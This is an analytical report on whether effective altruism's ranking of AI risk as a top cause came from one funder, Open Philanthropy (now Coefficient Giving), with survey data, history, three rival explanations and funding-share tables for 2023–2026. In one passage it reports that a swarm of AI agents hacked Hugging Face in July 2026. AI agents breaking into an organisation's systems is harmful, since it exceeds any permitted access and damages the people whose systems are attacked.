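# AI's Rank as a Top Cause While AI Safety Funding Diversified, 2023–2026

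## The claim about one dominant funder, and why 2023–2026 looks like a test of it

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members try to compare fields before choosing a charity, whereas most donors start with a field they already care about. They might ask, for example, whether a given sum would do more good against malaria or against the next pandemic. They call each such problem a "cause", and a cause ranking orders causes by how much priority each should get. For several years AI risk, the danger that advanced AI systems bring about a catastrophe, has been at or near the top of the movement's rankings. Critics have alleged that it got there because one organisation, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025), paid for most of the field. Between 2023 and 2026 other donors began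 to fund a good deal of this work too, which looks like a chance to check the allegation.

### The causes and how effective altruists rank them

Four causes come up in nearly every comparison. Global health and poverty includes preventing malaria and getting lead out of paint and spices in poor countries. Animal welfare mostly means farm animals, especially campaigns that press companies to improve conditions in their supply chains. Biosecurity means preparing for pandemics, including deliberately engineered ones. Work on AI risk, usually called AI safety, includes policy work and technical research on keeping advanced systems under control.

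Effective altruists commonly compare causes on three criteria, which Coefficient Giving (2025) set out in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money it already attracts. Tractability is how much progress further money could buy. Lead poisoning fairly clearly meets all three. It accounts for around 1 million deaths a year, philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it, and blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by roughly 30% after the authorities acted on contaminated turmeric.

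Nobody has numbers like these for AI. Coefficient Giving accepts that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative when the goal is something like lowering the probability of global catastrophe, and its staff rely more on qualitative comparison. A ranking that puts AI above malaria therefore depends heavily on judgment, which is a large part of why it matters who makes those judgments and who pays them.

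Saying that AI ranks first among causes is a slight simplification. A ranking can come from a survey, published advice or how donors divide their money, and the three need not agree. The best-known survey is the EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities. *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) reports how roughly 1,850 people rated each cause on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. AI risks and global health tied at the top, with about 70% of respondents calling each a top or near-top priority, though 35% gave AI the highest mark and 30% gave it to global health. Biosecurity came just behind, then animal welfare. When respondents divided the movement's resources by percentage, they gave about 37% to near-term causes that help humans and 35% to "longtermist" causes, which include AI and other global catastrophic risks.

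### How Open Philanthropy came to lead the field

In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and later of the software company Asana, were launching a foundation called Good Ventures and looking for guidance. They met the staff of GiveWell, which researches charities to find the most effective ones. That meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project which, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, explored what someone with millions or even billions of dollars should fund to have the greatest impact. GiveWell kept recommending proven health charities to ordinary donors, while the Labs staff could consider any cause.

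In *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2012) described an unusual arrangement in which two legally separate bodies planned to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, with a common priority list and a common process for funding requests. Each kept full authority over its own money, but he wrote that they had rarely needed to fall back on this. "The funder" in the allegation was therefore both a rich couple, who had spent a year talking to other philanthropists and advisers, and a research staff whose values the couple found closest to their own. An outsider can't easily tell whether the couple or the staff chose a given cause.

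GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017, and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019. Some links to GiveWell remain. Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's, and Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's operations at 20 percent of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017, since updated).

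Karnofsky first met the argument about AI risk in 2007 and doubted it for years, chiefly because so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he wrote that he had once seen the topic as "a strange preoccupation" of effective altruists and now thought they had been early to an important issue. He attributed the change to several things, including getting to know the AI research community, the reception of *Superintelligence* (a 2014 book on AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom), and reports from a safety conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held in Puerto Rico.

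Open Philanthropy began funding AI work as a smaller partner to Elon Musk. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* grant page records an award of $1,186,000 in August 2015 towards a call for research proposals, the first wave of a $10 million programme funded by Musk. Open Philanthropy made a larger commitment on 6 May 2016, when Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority that year. The post defined "transformative AI" as, roughly, AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

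Karnofsky gave his reasons in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and rated the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. The commitment was mainly of senior staff time, since few grants were ready to make. Musk had by then turned his attention to OpenAI, at the time a nonprofit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. To check the idea against outside opinion, his team asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers they did not know well and had 25 of them. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few prominent people who were probably sceptical declined to talk. One of his reservations was the risk of an "echo chamber", in which close advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced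 the team's view of how important AI was.

Effective altruists were worrying about AI before Open Philanthropy was, and Karnofsky feared that they had influenced him, not the reverse. This counts against the crudest version of the allegation, but it leaves open what happened after a small and rather eccentric concern gained a very large backer.

Open Philanthropy did try to write its reasoning down. In 2019 it was building a team to investigate the beliefs behind its choice of causes, with a special focus on AI. Carlsmith, who joined the team and eventually led it, recalled an early summary of the hypotheses in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025): "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Team members wrote long public reports on when transformative AI might arrive, how abruptly, how far it could speed up economic growth and how it could lead to catastrophe. The reports were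 meant to let a thoughtful reader who distrusted the team follow the argument and either accept it or show where it failed. The team began work about three years after the decision to prioritise AI, so its reports can't explain why Open Philanthropy made that decision, but they may well help explain why it kept to it.

By 2022–2023 Open Philanthropy was probably the world's largest funder of AI safety. The other big regular donor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The FTX Future Fund was briefly a third big donor before its parent company collapsed. Open Philanthropy was also growing fast overall. In its account of 2023, it reported about 110 staff and more than $750 million in annual giving across all causes.

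Coefficient Giving has remained a large part of the wider movement. The effective-giving newsletter *August 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by the donor community Giving What We Can that the movement's organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving accounted for about $1 billion. Some AI safety groups also owe their start to Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, its chief executive since 2023, discussed one of them, Redwood Research, in Smith's (2026) interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and said that infrastructure of this kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

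The new name, adopted on 18 November 2025, was meant to mark what the press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025) described as a move from working primarily with one philanthropic partner to supporting several major donors. The organisation has only partly made that move. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) gave the 2025 total as over $1 billion, with over $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, which still supplied roughly four fifths.

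### The allegation and the proposed test

Critics allege that AI ranks first because one very rich funder chose it, and the researchers, charities and career advisers who needed that funder's money followed. They add that anyone who thought the ranking was wrong had a reason to keep quiet.

By 2023, some people inside and outside the movement were already suspicious of the money behind it. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more than the present* (2022) reported that some voters suspected outside financial interests were using Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon whose platform stressed economic growth and preparedness for pandemics and other disasters. Expensive television advertising and the hint of cryptocurrency money had made them suspicious.

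Some people who share the movement's aims also worry about concentrated funding. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the organisation's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The post gives farm animal welfare and the effective-giving ecosystem as examples of areas where Coefficient Giving is the main or only funder. Neither area tops the survey ranking, so a single dominant funder is evidently not enough to put a cause first.

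If one dominant funder's money keeps AI ranked as a top cause, AI should slip in the ranking as other donors come in and that funder's share of AI safety funding falls, because fewer people would depend on agreeing with it for funding. If its share falls and AI keeps its rank, the money may not have been the cause. The years from 2023 seem to fit this test because governments, other private donors and people with shares in AI companies all began to fund AI safety.

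People can reasonably dispute all three parts of the test: whether the funder's share fell, whether AI kept its rank, and what follows if both happened.

The dominant funder's share of AI safety funding depends on its own giving and the total, and both have been growing. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 survey of donors, still lists Coefficient Giving as the field's biggest funder and reports that its donations more than doubled in a year. The same survey finds that other funders grew as fast or faster, but all the large ones except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. The share also depends on whether one counts government budgets and the safety teams inside AI companies. Coefficient Giving has itself argued that many AI groups, especially in policy, need more diverse funders, since a right-of-centre group gains from having recognisably right-of-centre donors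 and a group working on European policy gains from having European ones. If new donors arrived partly because it urged them to, a lower share need not mean less influence.

Whether AI held its rank depends on the ranking used. AI was level with global health in the 2024 survey, but ranking causes by dollars can produce a different order from ranking them by survey answers in any given year. Effective altruists favour neglected causes, so each new donor to AI safety should lower AI's rank, other things equal, even if nobody had ever ranked causes to please a funder. A fall in AI's rank would therefore be consistent with both the allegation and an honest application of the movement's criteria.

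The hardest part of the test is inferring from AI's rank how much one dominant funder mattered. A cause may stay at the top for different reasons than it got there, and careers and institutions that one donor built can outlast that donor's dominance. AI itself also changed while the funding did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just before the period begins, and AI systems have become far more capable since, which gives people a reason to rank AI highly regardless of who funds AI safety.

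### Timeline, November 2022 to September 2026

- November 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX files for bankruptcy and its Future Fund shuts down. OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- April 2023: The British government announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models.
- October 2023: The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announces a $10 million AI safety fund.
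- December 2023: OpenAI announces $10 million in grants for technical safety research.
- April 2024: Karnofsky leaves Open Philanthropy.
- 2024: Open Philanthropy starts the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which Coefficient Giving describes as the beginning in earnest of its dedicated work with donors beyond Good Ventures.
- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving. In the same month, Smith reports, it makes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research.
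- 12 March 2026: Berger announces that Coefficient Giving directed more in 2025 than in any earlier year.
- 23 July 2026: Coefficient Giving announces $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, the subject of the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. Its earlier plan for the year was $175 million.
- September 2026: Smith reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public for the first time later in the year, and that a surge of new giving is expected to follow.

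## Three explanations of why AI ranked first

People who argue about the allegation mostly agree on the early history but disagree about why AI ranked first. Some think the money put it there. Others think the funder and the movement found the same arguments convincing, and that events have since confirmed them. A third group thinks one circle of friends and colleagues produced both the ranking and the money, in which case it may not matter much which member of the circle provides the funding.

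No one who holds these views has set them out as numbered premises, and each person would probably word some premises differently. Several also provide good evidence for a view they don't hold.

### The money explanation

About ten effective altruists gave the fullest version from inside the movement in *Doing EA Better*, a very long essay that they published anonymously in 2023, soon after FTX collapsed. Most of them worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), so they were writing about the people who might pay their own salaries. Their case, together with those of other critics, comes to roughly this:

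1. One funder pays for so much of the field that most organisations in it could not replace its money.
2. A funder in that position shapes which problems people study, whom organisations hire and which critics get a hearing.
3. This funder treated AI as the main issue, and its donors' background in technology made AI an attractive choice.
4. The movement therefore came to rank AI first mainly because the funder did.

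The essay gave considerable evidence that the movement depended on Open Philanthropy. It described the funder's "almost hegemonic funding role" in many areas of existential risk, and said that almost all of the movement's organisations had either started with its money or grown on it, including 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group. Many smaller grantmakers also drew on Open Philanthropy's money, so an applicant it turned down could not count on an independent second opinion. Open Philanthropy had some worries of its own. On the page for its three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it was comfortable with the share of OpenAI's funding it would provide, but less comfortable with its share for other AI grantees.

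The July 2026 forum post that compares Coefficient Giving to a monopsony contains a more general version of the argument. Its author, who advises major donors, thinks what matters is whether a grantee could find another majority funder if its main one withdrew, not how many grantmakers there are. He thinks it often could not. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. One programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organisation survives, and that officer's blind spots can become the whole field's. He also thinks a dominant funder largely determines which causes and organisations anyone evaluates, because smaller funders tend to follow its assessments.

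That last claim nearly explains how AI got its rank, but he doesn't present it as an explanation. He is arguing about concentration in general, in global health as much as in AI, and he concludes that donors should build a few more large grantmakers. He runs an advisory firm and a small fund, and tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

One objection to the premise about dependence is that AI safety researchers can find work elsewhere, unlike people in most charities. Berger writes in his letter that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies, and expect to do comparable good there. Someone with such an offer has little reason to flatter a foundation. But the offers reached this size fairly late, and they go to people who already work on AI. AI companies won't pay someone to argue that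 the movement should put climate change or malaria first.

The evidence about muted criticism is more personal. *Doing EA Better* was published anonymously because its writers feared for their careers and funding. It reports that several senior people in the field tried to prevent the publication of Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk*, which criticised some of the movement's approaches to existential risk, largely because they feared offending powerful funders. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Another critic used a pseudonym to enter a contest for criticisms of effective altruism. The entry, which warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, won nothing, and FTX collapsed soon afterwards.

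Most of this is arguably evidence of fear rather than punishment. Prominent funders had said that critics should feel free to apply, and the essay accepted that they meant it. The essay did give first-hand reports of grantmakers dismissing scientific work because the people behind it were not "value-aligned", meaning roughly that they did not share the movement's usual views, but it named no case that an outsider could check. Fear may still be enough to discourage criticism. According to the essay, the discouragement in the Cremer and Kemp affair came from colleagues, without funders having to do anything.

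A bigger weakness is that Cremer and Kemp were criticising how people study existential risk. Even if nervous colleagues tried to suppress that paper, they didn't necessarily stop anyone from arguing for malaria nets over AI. About as many respondents to the 2024 EA Survey gave high priority to global health as to AI.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and found various and contested ambitions to direct how knowledge is produced and to redraw the boundaries of expert communities. If these ambitions exist in all three areas and only AI ranked first, they can't be the whole explanation.

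The premise about technology donors is hard to test. The essay argued that people who had made their fortunes in computing would naturally find AI the most interesting threat, and that a global catastrophe was one of the few ways rich people could come to harm. Climate change and poverty mostly hurt people who are already poor. The essay accepted that the match between the movement's priorities and its donors' interests might be a coincidence, and that the priorities might be right.

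Tuna's recollections don't fit this premise very well. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford University's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), she recalled that she and Moskovitz started with no preconceptions about where to give. She said that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared mainly about global health, and that she was glad colleagues were working on AI safety but did not feel the same urgency.

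A critic could answer that a donor's background can matter even if the donor has no pet cause. Tuna relied on the judgement of the staff, so it matters where she found them and whom they knew. This is reasonable, but it largely replaces the donors' own interests with the staff's social circle as the explanation.

Another critic of the movement has produced the best evidence against the conclusion that money made the ranking. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, analysed 4,836 texts after four years of reading the movement's forums without taking part. The texts indicate that AI and existential risk were on the founders' agenda from the start, while the public mostly heard about poverty. Toby Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford when he conceived Giving What We Can in 2007, and Bostrom helped to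 create its first logo. In 2012, the year the movement formally launched, its co-founder William MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animals and that the arguments about existential risk then often convinced them. Many journalists have written that Silicon Valley money diverted the movement from poverty, an account Gleiberman regards as oversimplified and revisionist.

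Still, a few founders' interest in AI does not mean that the movement ranked it first. Gleiberman describes an inner circle that steers the movement, partly through its influence over funding. Its leaders began to endorse AI more openly around 2016 and 2017, just after Open Philanthropy made its large commitment, and many of the people who resisted seem to have drifted away since 2018. This evidence is fairly consistent with the claim that money amplified an existing interest in AI, but not with the claim that money created that interest.

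### The reasons explanation

The main holders of this view are the people who directed the money, which is unsurprising, since it reflects well on them. They think that good arguments persuaded them, that the same arguments persuaded the movement, and that events have shown the arguments to be right:

1. In 2015 AI risk looked like a small chance of an enormous outcome, in a field that almost nobody funded.
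2. The people in charge of the money doubted this at first, and the case won them over anyway.
3. AI has since progressed much as the worried people predicted.
4. Anyone who weighs the same evidence carefully would therefore put AI at or near the top, whoever pays for the work.

In his interview with Smith, Berger said his colleagues originally thought that AI might shape everything, and that "a low probability, but a really big outcome" justified the attention. Other people mostly found this weird. He thinks philanthropists are well placed to back a strong ethical argument that could not win a majority vote and has no obvious market.

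*Doing EA Better* objects to this style of reasoning. There is no track record of AI catastrophes to check an estimate against, so the answer depends heavily on the number one starts with, and a person can justify nearly anything by choosing suitable numbers. Professional disaster planners tend to look for measures that would work across many possible futures, and are wary of putting most of their effort into whichever bet has the highest expected value.

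Karnofsky used to have a similar reaction. He was suspicious of any "simple, logical argument with no clear flaws" that led to a surprising conclusion, and expected it to fail on closer inspection. Reading the history of philanthropy helped change his mind, because he kept finding people who had been right mainly by thinking hard. He also decided that no academic field was the obvious source of expertise on AI risk, so he gave less weight to experts' lack of concern. This removes a reason to dismiss the risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is large.

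The reluctance of the people in charge is easier to document. Karnofsky, Berger and Tuna had more say over the money than almost anyone. Karnofsky was a sceptic for years. Berger, who worked mostly on global health, initially doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, and he began each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down. Tuna gives a similar account of herself.

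Open Philanthropy's later investigations of its own beliefs also count in its favour. Carlsmith recalls that his team took GiveWell's public write-ups on malaria nets as a model because interested readers could study them in depth and others could at least spot-check them.

But reluctant converts may remember their changes of mind too favorably, and all three relied considerably on other people. Tuna told Stanford PACS that no single argument had changed her mind. She equally credited watching the evidence of AI progress accumulate and "trusting the colleagues who were closest to ...". Karnofsky came to think that effective altruists had been right about AI and several other causes, so he raised his estimate of how well their excitement predicted what he would find promising. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had driven one another. The people who did the investigations worked for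 the funder whose beliefs they were checking, and they knew that most of their audience would never read the reports closely.

None of this shows that the conclusion was wrong, since everyone relies on colleagues for things they can't check themselves. But the funder's conversion is weak evidence that an outsider would have converted too, so the reasons explanation relies instead on what AI systems have done since, which anyone can observe.

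AI progress has mostly supported the views of people who worried about it early. ChatGPT appeared seven years after Open Philanthropy's first AI grant. In March 2026 Berger conceded that people who expected human-level AI soon had predicted events much better than he had, and that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most forecasters and subject experts had expected. His letter reproduced a chart from METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. The chart's scale ran from four seconds to ten hours to cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6. By then METR was struggling to continue these measurements because the newest models could do most of its tasks.

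In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. According to Smith, OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped start. Berger said that the early bets on AI safety "look quite prescient", and that the world was now seeing exactly what his colleagues had predicted many years earlier.

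This progress supports "AI soon" much more directly than "AI bad", in the shorthand of Carlsmith's team, because a very capable system can still be harmless. The Hugging Face intrusion is more direct evidence of danger, since AI agents broke into a real organisation's systems, but it was far from a catastrophe. Berger also cautioned that expecting a recent trend to continue can drive bubbles. A defender of the ranking would say that it never required certainty. Karnofsky thought a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was enough to justify a major commitment, and several years of fast progress should have raised that number.

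The timing is a more serious problem. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* notes that the organisation has argued since 2016 that AI could pose catastrophic risks, and that its concern is not a reaction to ChatGPT. Gleiberman finds AI and other existential risks consistently at the top of the organisation's list of pressing problems since the same year. Events from 2022 onwards therefore cannot have started the ranking, although they could well have sustained it.

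The 2016 date doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations either, because Open Philanthropy also made AI a major priority that year. The career advisers may have responded to the funding, both organisations may have responded to the same arguments, or both may have heard those arguments from the same friends.

The remaining explanation is that any careful person would rank AI first. According to *Doing EA Better*, a large proportion of researchers on catastrophic risk, plausibly a sizeable majority, would reject Open Philanthropy's priorities, its methods or its habit of splitting the subject into separate risks. The essay cites no survey for this, and most of it predates ChatGPT's release. Some of those researchers may well have changed their minds since. It would help a great deal to know how many did so without Open Philanthropy's funding or contact with its staff.

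### The network explanation

Two articles from November 2026 give this view in a sharp form. In the socialist magazine Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that the movement, judged by where its money goes, mainly cultivates a "self-selecting, insular subculture" around the technology industry. The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, wondered what Anthropic's staff would do with the fortunes that its sale of shares had just given them on paper. Neither was trying to explain a survey result. But their points, together with some older evidence, make up an argument:

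1. The people who first argued for AI safety, the funder's staff and the founders of AI companies belonged to one social circle.
2. By the movement's own criteria AI safety should not come first, so something else must keep it there.
3. People in the circle gain work, status or wealth from AI's importance, and can easily persuade themselves that what suits them is good for everyone.
4. Donors who got rich from AI belong to the same circle, so their money will leave the ranking much as it is.

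On the page for its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy disclosed close social ties between the two organizations. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy had picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the two companies that best fitted what it was looking for, based largely on its technical advisers' views. Both Amodeis later helped found Anthropic.

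*Doing EA Better* gives more examples. Luke Muehlhauser left his job as MIRI's director to join Open Philanthropy in May 2015, a year before it made AI a major priority. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 less than two years after he moved, and its grants to MIRI had passed $14 million by the time of the essay. Six of Open Philanthropy's staff, roughly a tenth, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. *Doing EA Better* describes this as an unhealthy revolving door but deliberately avoids accusing anyone of malpractice.

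One innocent explanation is that very few people worried about AI risk in 2015, so most of them knew each other, and any funder that took up the subject would have hired from the same small group. Open Philanthropy also had conflict-of-interest rules. It asked staff who investigated grants to disclose relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors who might overlap with their grantmaking, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers then listed the conflicts that called for action.

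Rules like these can stop someone from favouring a friend's application. They can't do much about the earlier decision to give AI a budget if everyone whose advice the funder valued already agreed on it. But knowing people doesn't show who influenced whom, and Karnofsky was slow to be persuaded. He did list getting to know some effective altruists better among the things that made him less sceptical of the kinds of ideas they pursue, which is roughly what one would expect if the network explanation were right.

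Davis argues against AI safety using the movement's own criteria. He finds that more than half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI, and he can't reconcile this with a policy of funding neglected and tractable problems. Anthropic had just begun selling shares at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, and he thinks few problems have ever been less neglected economically. He also sees a growing consensus that AI safety is not tractable at present, because nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe. In his view, the funding is a way to "spread money around a self-selecting community" through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

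The point about neglect is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's share price reflects what investors expect to earn from AI, not how much anyone spends on preventing a catastrophe. In her interview with Stanford PACS, Tuna contrasted the very strong commercial incentives to make AI more capable with the lack of comparable incentives to deploy it safely. Davis's partial answer is that much technical safety research also makes models perform better, and he cites interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and training on human feedback. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for such research, though hardly for all of the policy work or the testing of dangerous abilities that philanthropists also fund.

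The two sides are partly addressing different questions about tractability. Berger reported that better models had made experimental safety work more tractable by early 2025, and that by then the field lacked money and skilled people more than it lacked useful lines of research. This could be true even if the field had no overall plan.

Davis's argument is about what keeps AI at the top, not how it got there. Even if he is right about 2026, AI safety might have met all three criteria in 2016, when far fewer people worked on it.

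The premise about self-interest draws more on Stock. She thinks that utilitarians, who judge an action by how much good it does overall, can often convince themselves that "self-serving actions are for the general good". Critics have accused effective altruists of defending mansions and luxury vegan restaurants as ways to win over rich donors. AI researchers might reason in the same way about the importance of AI research. But Stock also reports that Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that most of the staff seem sincere. Gleiberman, a critic of the movement, has no doubt that its members believe they are doing good.

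Sincerity doesn't really answer the argument, since a close-knit group can sincerely hold a mistaken belief. The problem with the argument is that people can rationalise in any direction. An AI company's shareholders may profit when the public thinks AI is very important, but they could lose a lot if safety advocates persuaded governments to slow the company down, so self-interest alone doesn't predict that they would rank AI safety first.

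The last premise is a prediction, so it can be checked. Anthropic may well have selected its staff for agreement with the movement. Stock cites a former employee who remembers an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and who wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI money. If he is right, Coefficient Giving will distribute much of the money that was supposed to dilute its influence.

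Berger denies that his organisation is an arm of one company. He told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said that many of its staff come from outside effective altruism. His example was a vaccine developer who cares about better vaccines. This is a fair reply to the charge of insularity, but it doesn't show that outsiders chose AI. He also said the OpenAI Foundation had hired away his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on using AI against disease. People in the same network evidently move between funders, and some then work on health. Amodei denies any current affiliation with effective altruism.

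No evidence could count against the network explanation without some limit on who belongs to the network. AI safety is still a fairly small field, and one can connect almost any donor to Coefficient Giving through a former colleague or a conference. People who favor this explanation need to say in advance who would count as an outsider. A reasonable standard is a funder who has not been persuaded, advised or made rich by the people and companies around Coefficient Giving.

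### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations allow AI to stay on top if the dominant funder's share holds steady, so that result would tell us very little about which one is right. If the share falls, the money explanation predicts that AI's rank will fall even if the donors who make up the difference are old friends of the funder, because grantees could apply elsewhere. The network explanation predicts a fall in rank only if the new donors are strangers to the funder. The reasons explanation predicts no fall in either case unless the evidence about AI changes or so much money arrives that AI safety is no longer neglected.

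| Explanation | If the dominant funder's share falls | If its share does not fall | If outsiders enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money made the ranking | AI slips, probably after a delay, and grantees criticise the ranking more openly | AI stays on top, even if the case for it gets weaker | Most outsiders choose other causes, and the groups they fund stop following the dominant funder's ranking |
| Arguments and events made the ranking | AI stays near the top while the evidence of danger holds up, and slips somewhat if new money makes it less neglected | AI's rank follows the evidence, and would drop if progress stalled or the danger receded | Outsiders who study the evidence also put AI near the top |
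| A shared network made both the ranking and the money | AI stays on top if people from the same circle supply the new money, and slips if strangers do | AI stays on top while the circle still agrees about it | Outsiders rank AI lower or worry about different AI problems, and AI slips as they gain influence |

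## Whether Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding fell

Open Philanthropy's share of private AI safety funding seems to have held steady or risen between 2023 and 2025, but it will probably fall in 2026, from about 70% to between half and two-thirds. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, is on course to commit about six times as much to AI in 2026 as in 2024, so its share can fall only if other donors' giving grows even faster. Its share of funding decisions has probably changed less than its share of the money, because its staff also advise other donors and there is little sign that its largest grantees depend on it less.

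These answers are rough because nobody publishes a reliable annual total for the field. Anyone estimating it has to add up what individual funders report, and funders count different things.

### Adding up the private money

The most useful record for 2023 is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. He used the main funds' grant databases to count funding for work on severe risks from advanced AI, excluding subjects such as privacy, fairness and disinformation. By his count, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy's share of the three funders' $80.3 million total was therefore 57%.

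For 2024, McAleese lists $63.6 million, $13.2 million and $4 million for the same funds, which puts Open Philanthropy's share at 79%. Most of this jump comes from an apparent steep drop in SFF's funding. But SFF's own annual totals, reproduced in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, rose from $33 million to $41 million over the same two years. With those totals, Open Philanthropy's share still rose, but only from 55% to 59%.

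The funder's own totals are much higher than McAleese's. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists funding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations), with over $1 billion on track for 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its 2024 figure is 2.6 times McAleese's, so his 2023 figure is probably too low to compare with the later years. If he undercounted by the same factor in 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $120 million that year and its share was nearer 78%.

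The bulletin covers more donors. Its edition of 1 November 2026 has these rows:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A guess from grants in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page it later removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A ceiling that covers all its causes |
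| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | A target in a job posting |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | A guess |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants up to November, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | A €50M pledge over three to seven years |
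| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Donations up to November, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | An estimate for a fund still raising money |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total ($409 million of $566 million) and 54% of the 2026 total ($1,000 million of $1,852 million). The $409 million is the sum of two funds on its website, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Its own 2025 figure of $351 million is probably more comparable to the $1 billion for 2026, since both come from the same post and have the same stated scope. Using it lowers the 2025 share to 69%.

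Putting the years together gives the following. The two rows for 2024 show how much depends on who does the counting.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Other private funders counted | Its share | Source of its figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46M | $34M | 57% | McAleese |
| 2024 | $64M | $17M | 79% | McAleese |
| 2024 | $168M | about $75M | 69% | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351M | $157M | 69% | Coefficient Giving |
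| 2026, expected | $1,000M | $852M | 54% | Coefficient Giving |

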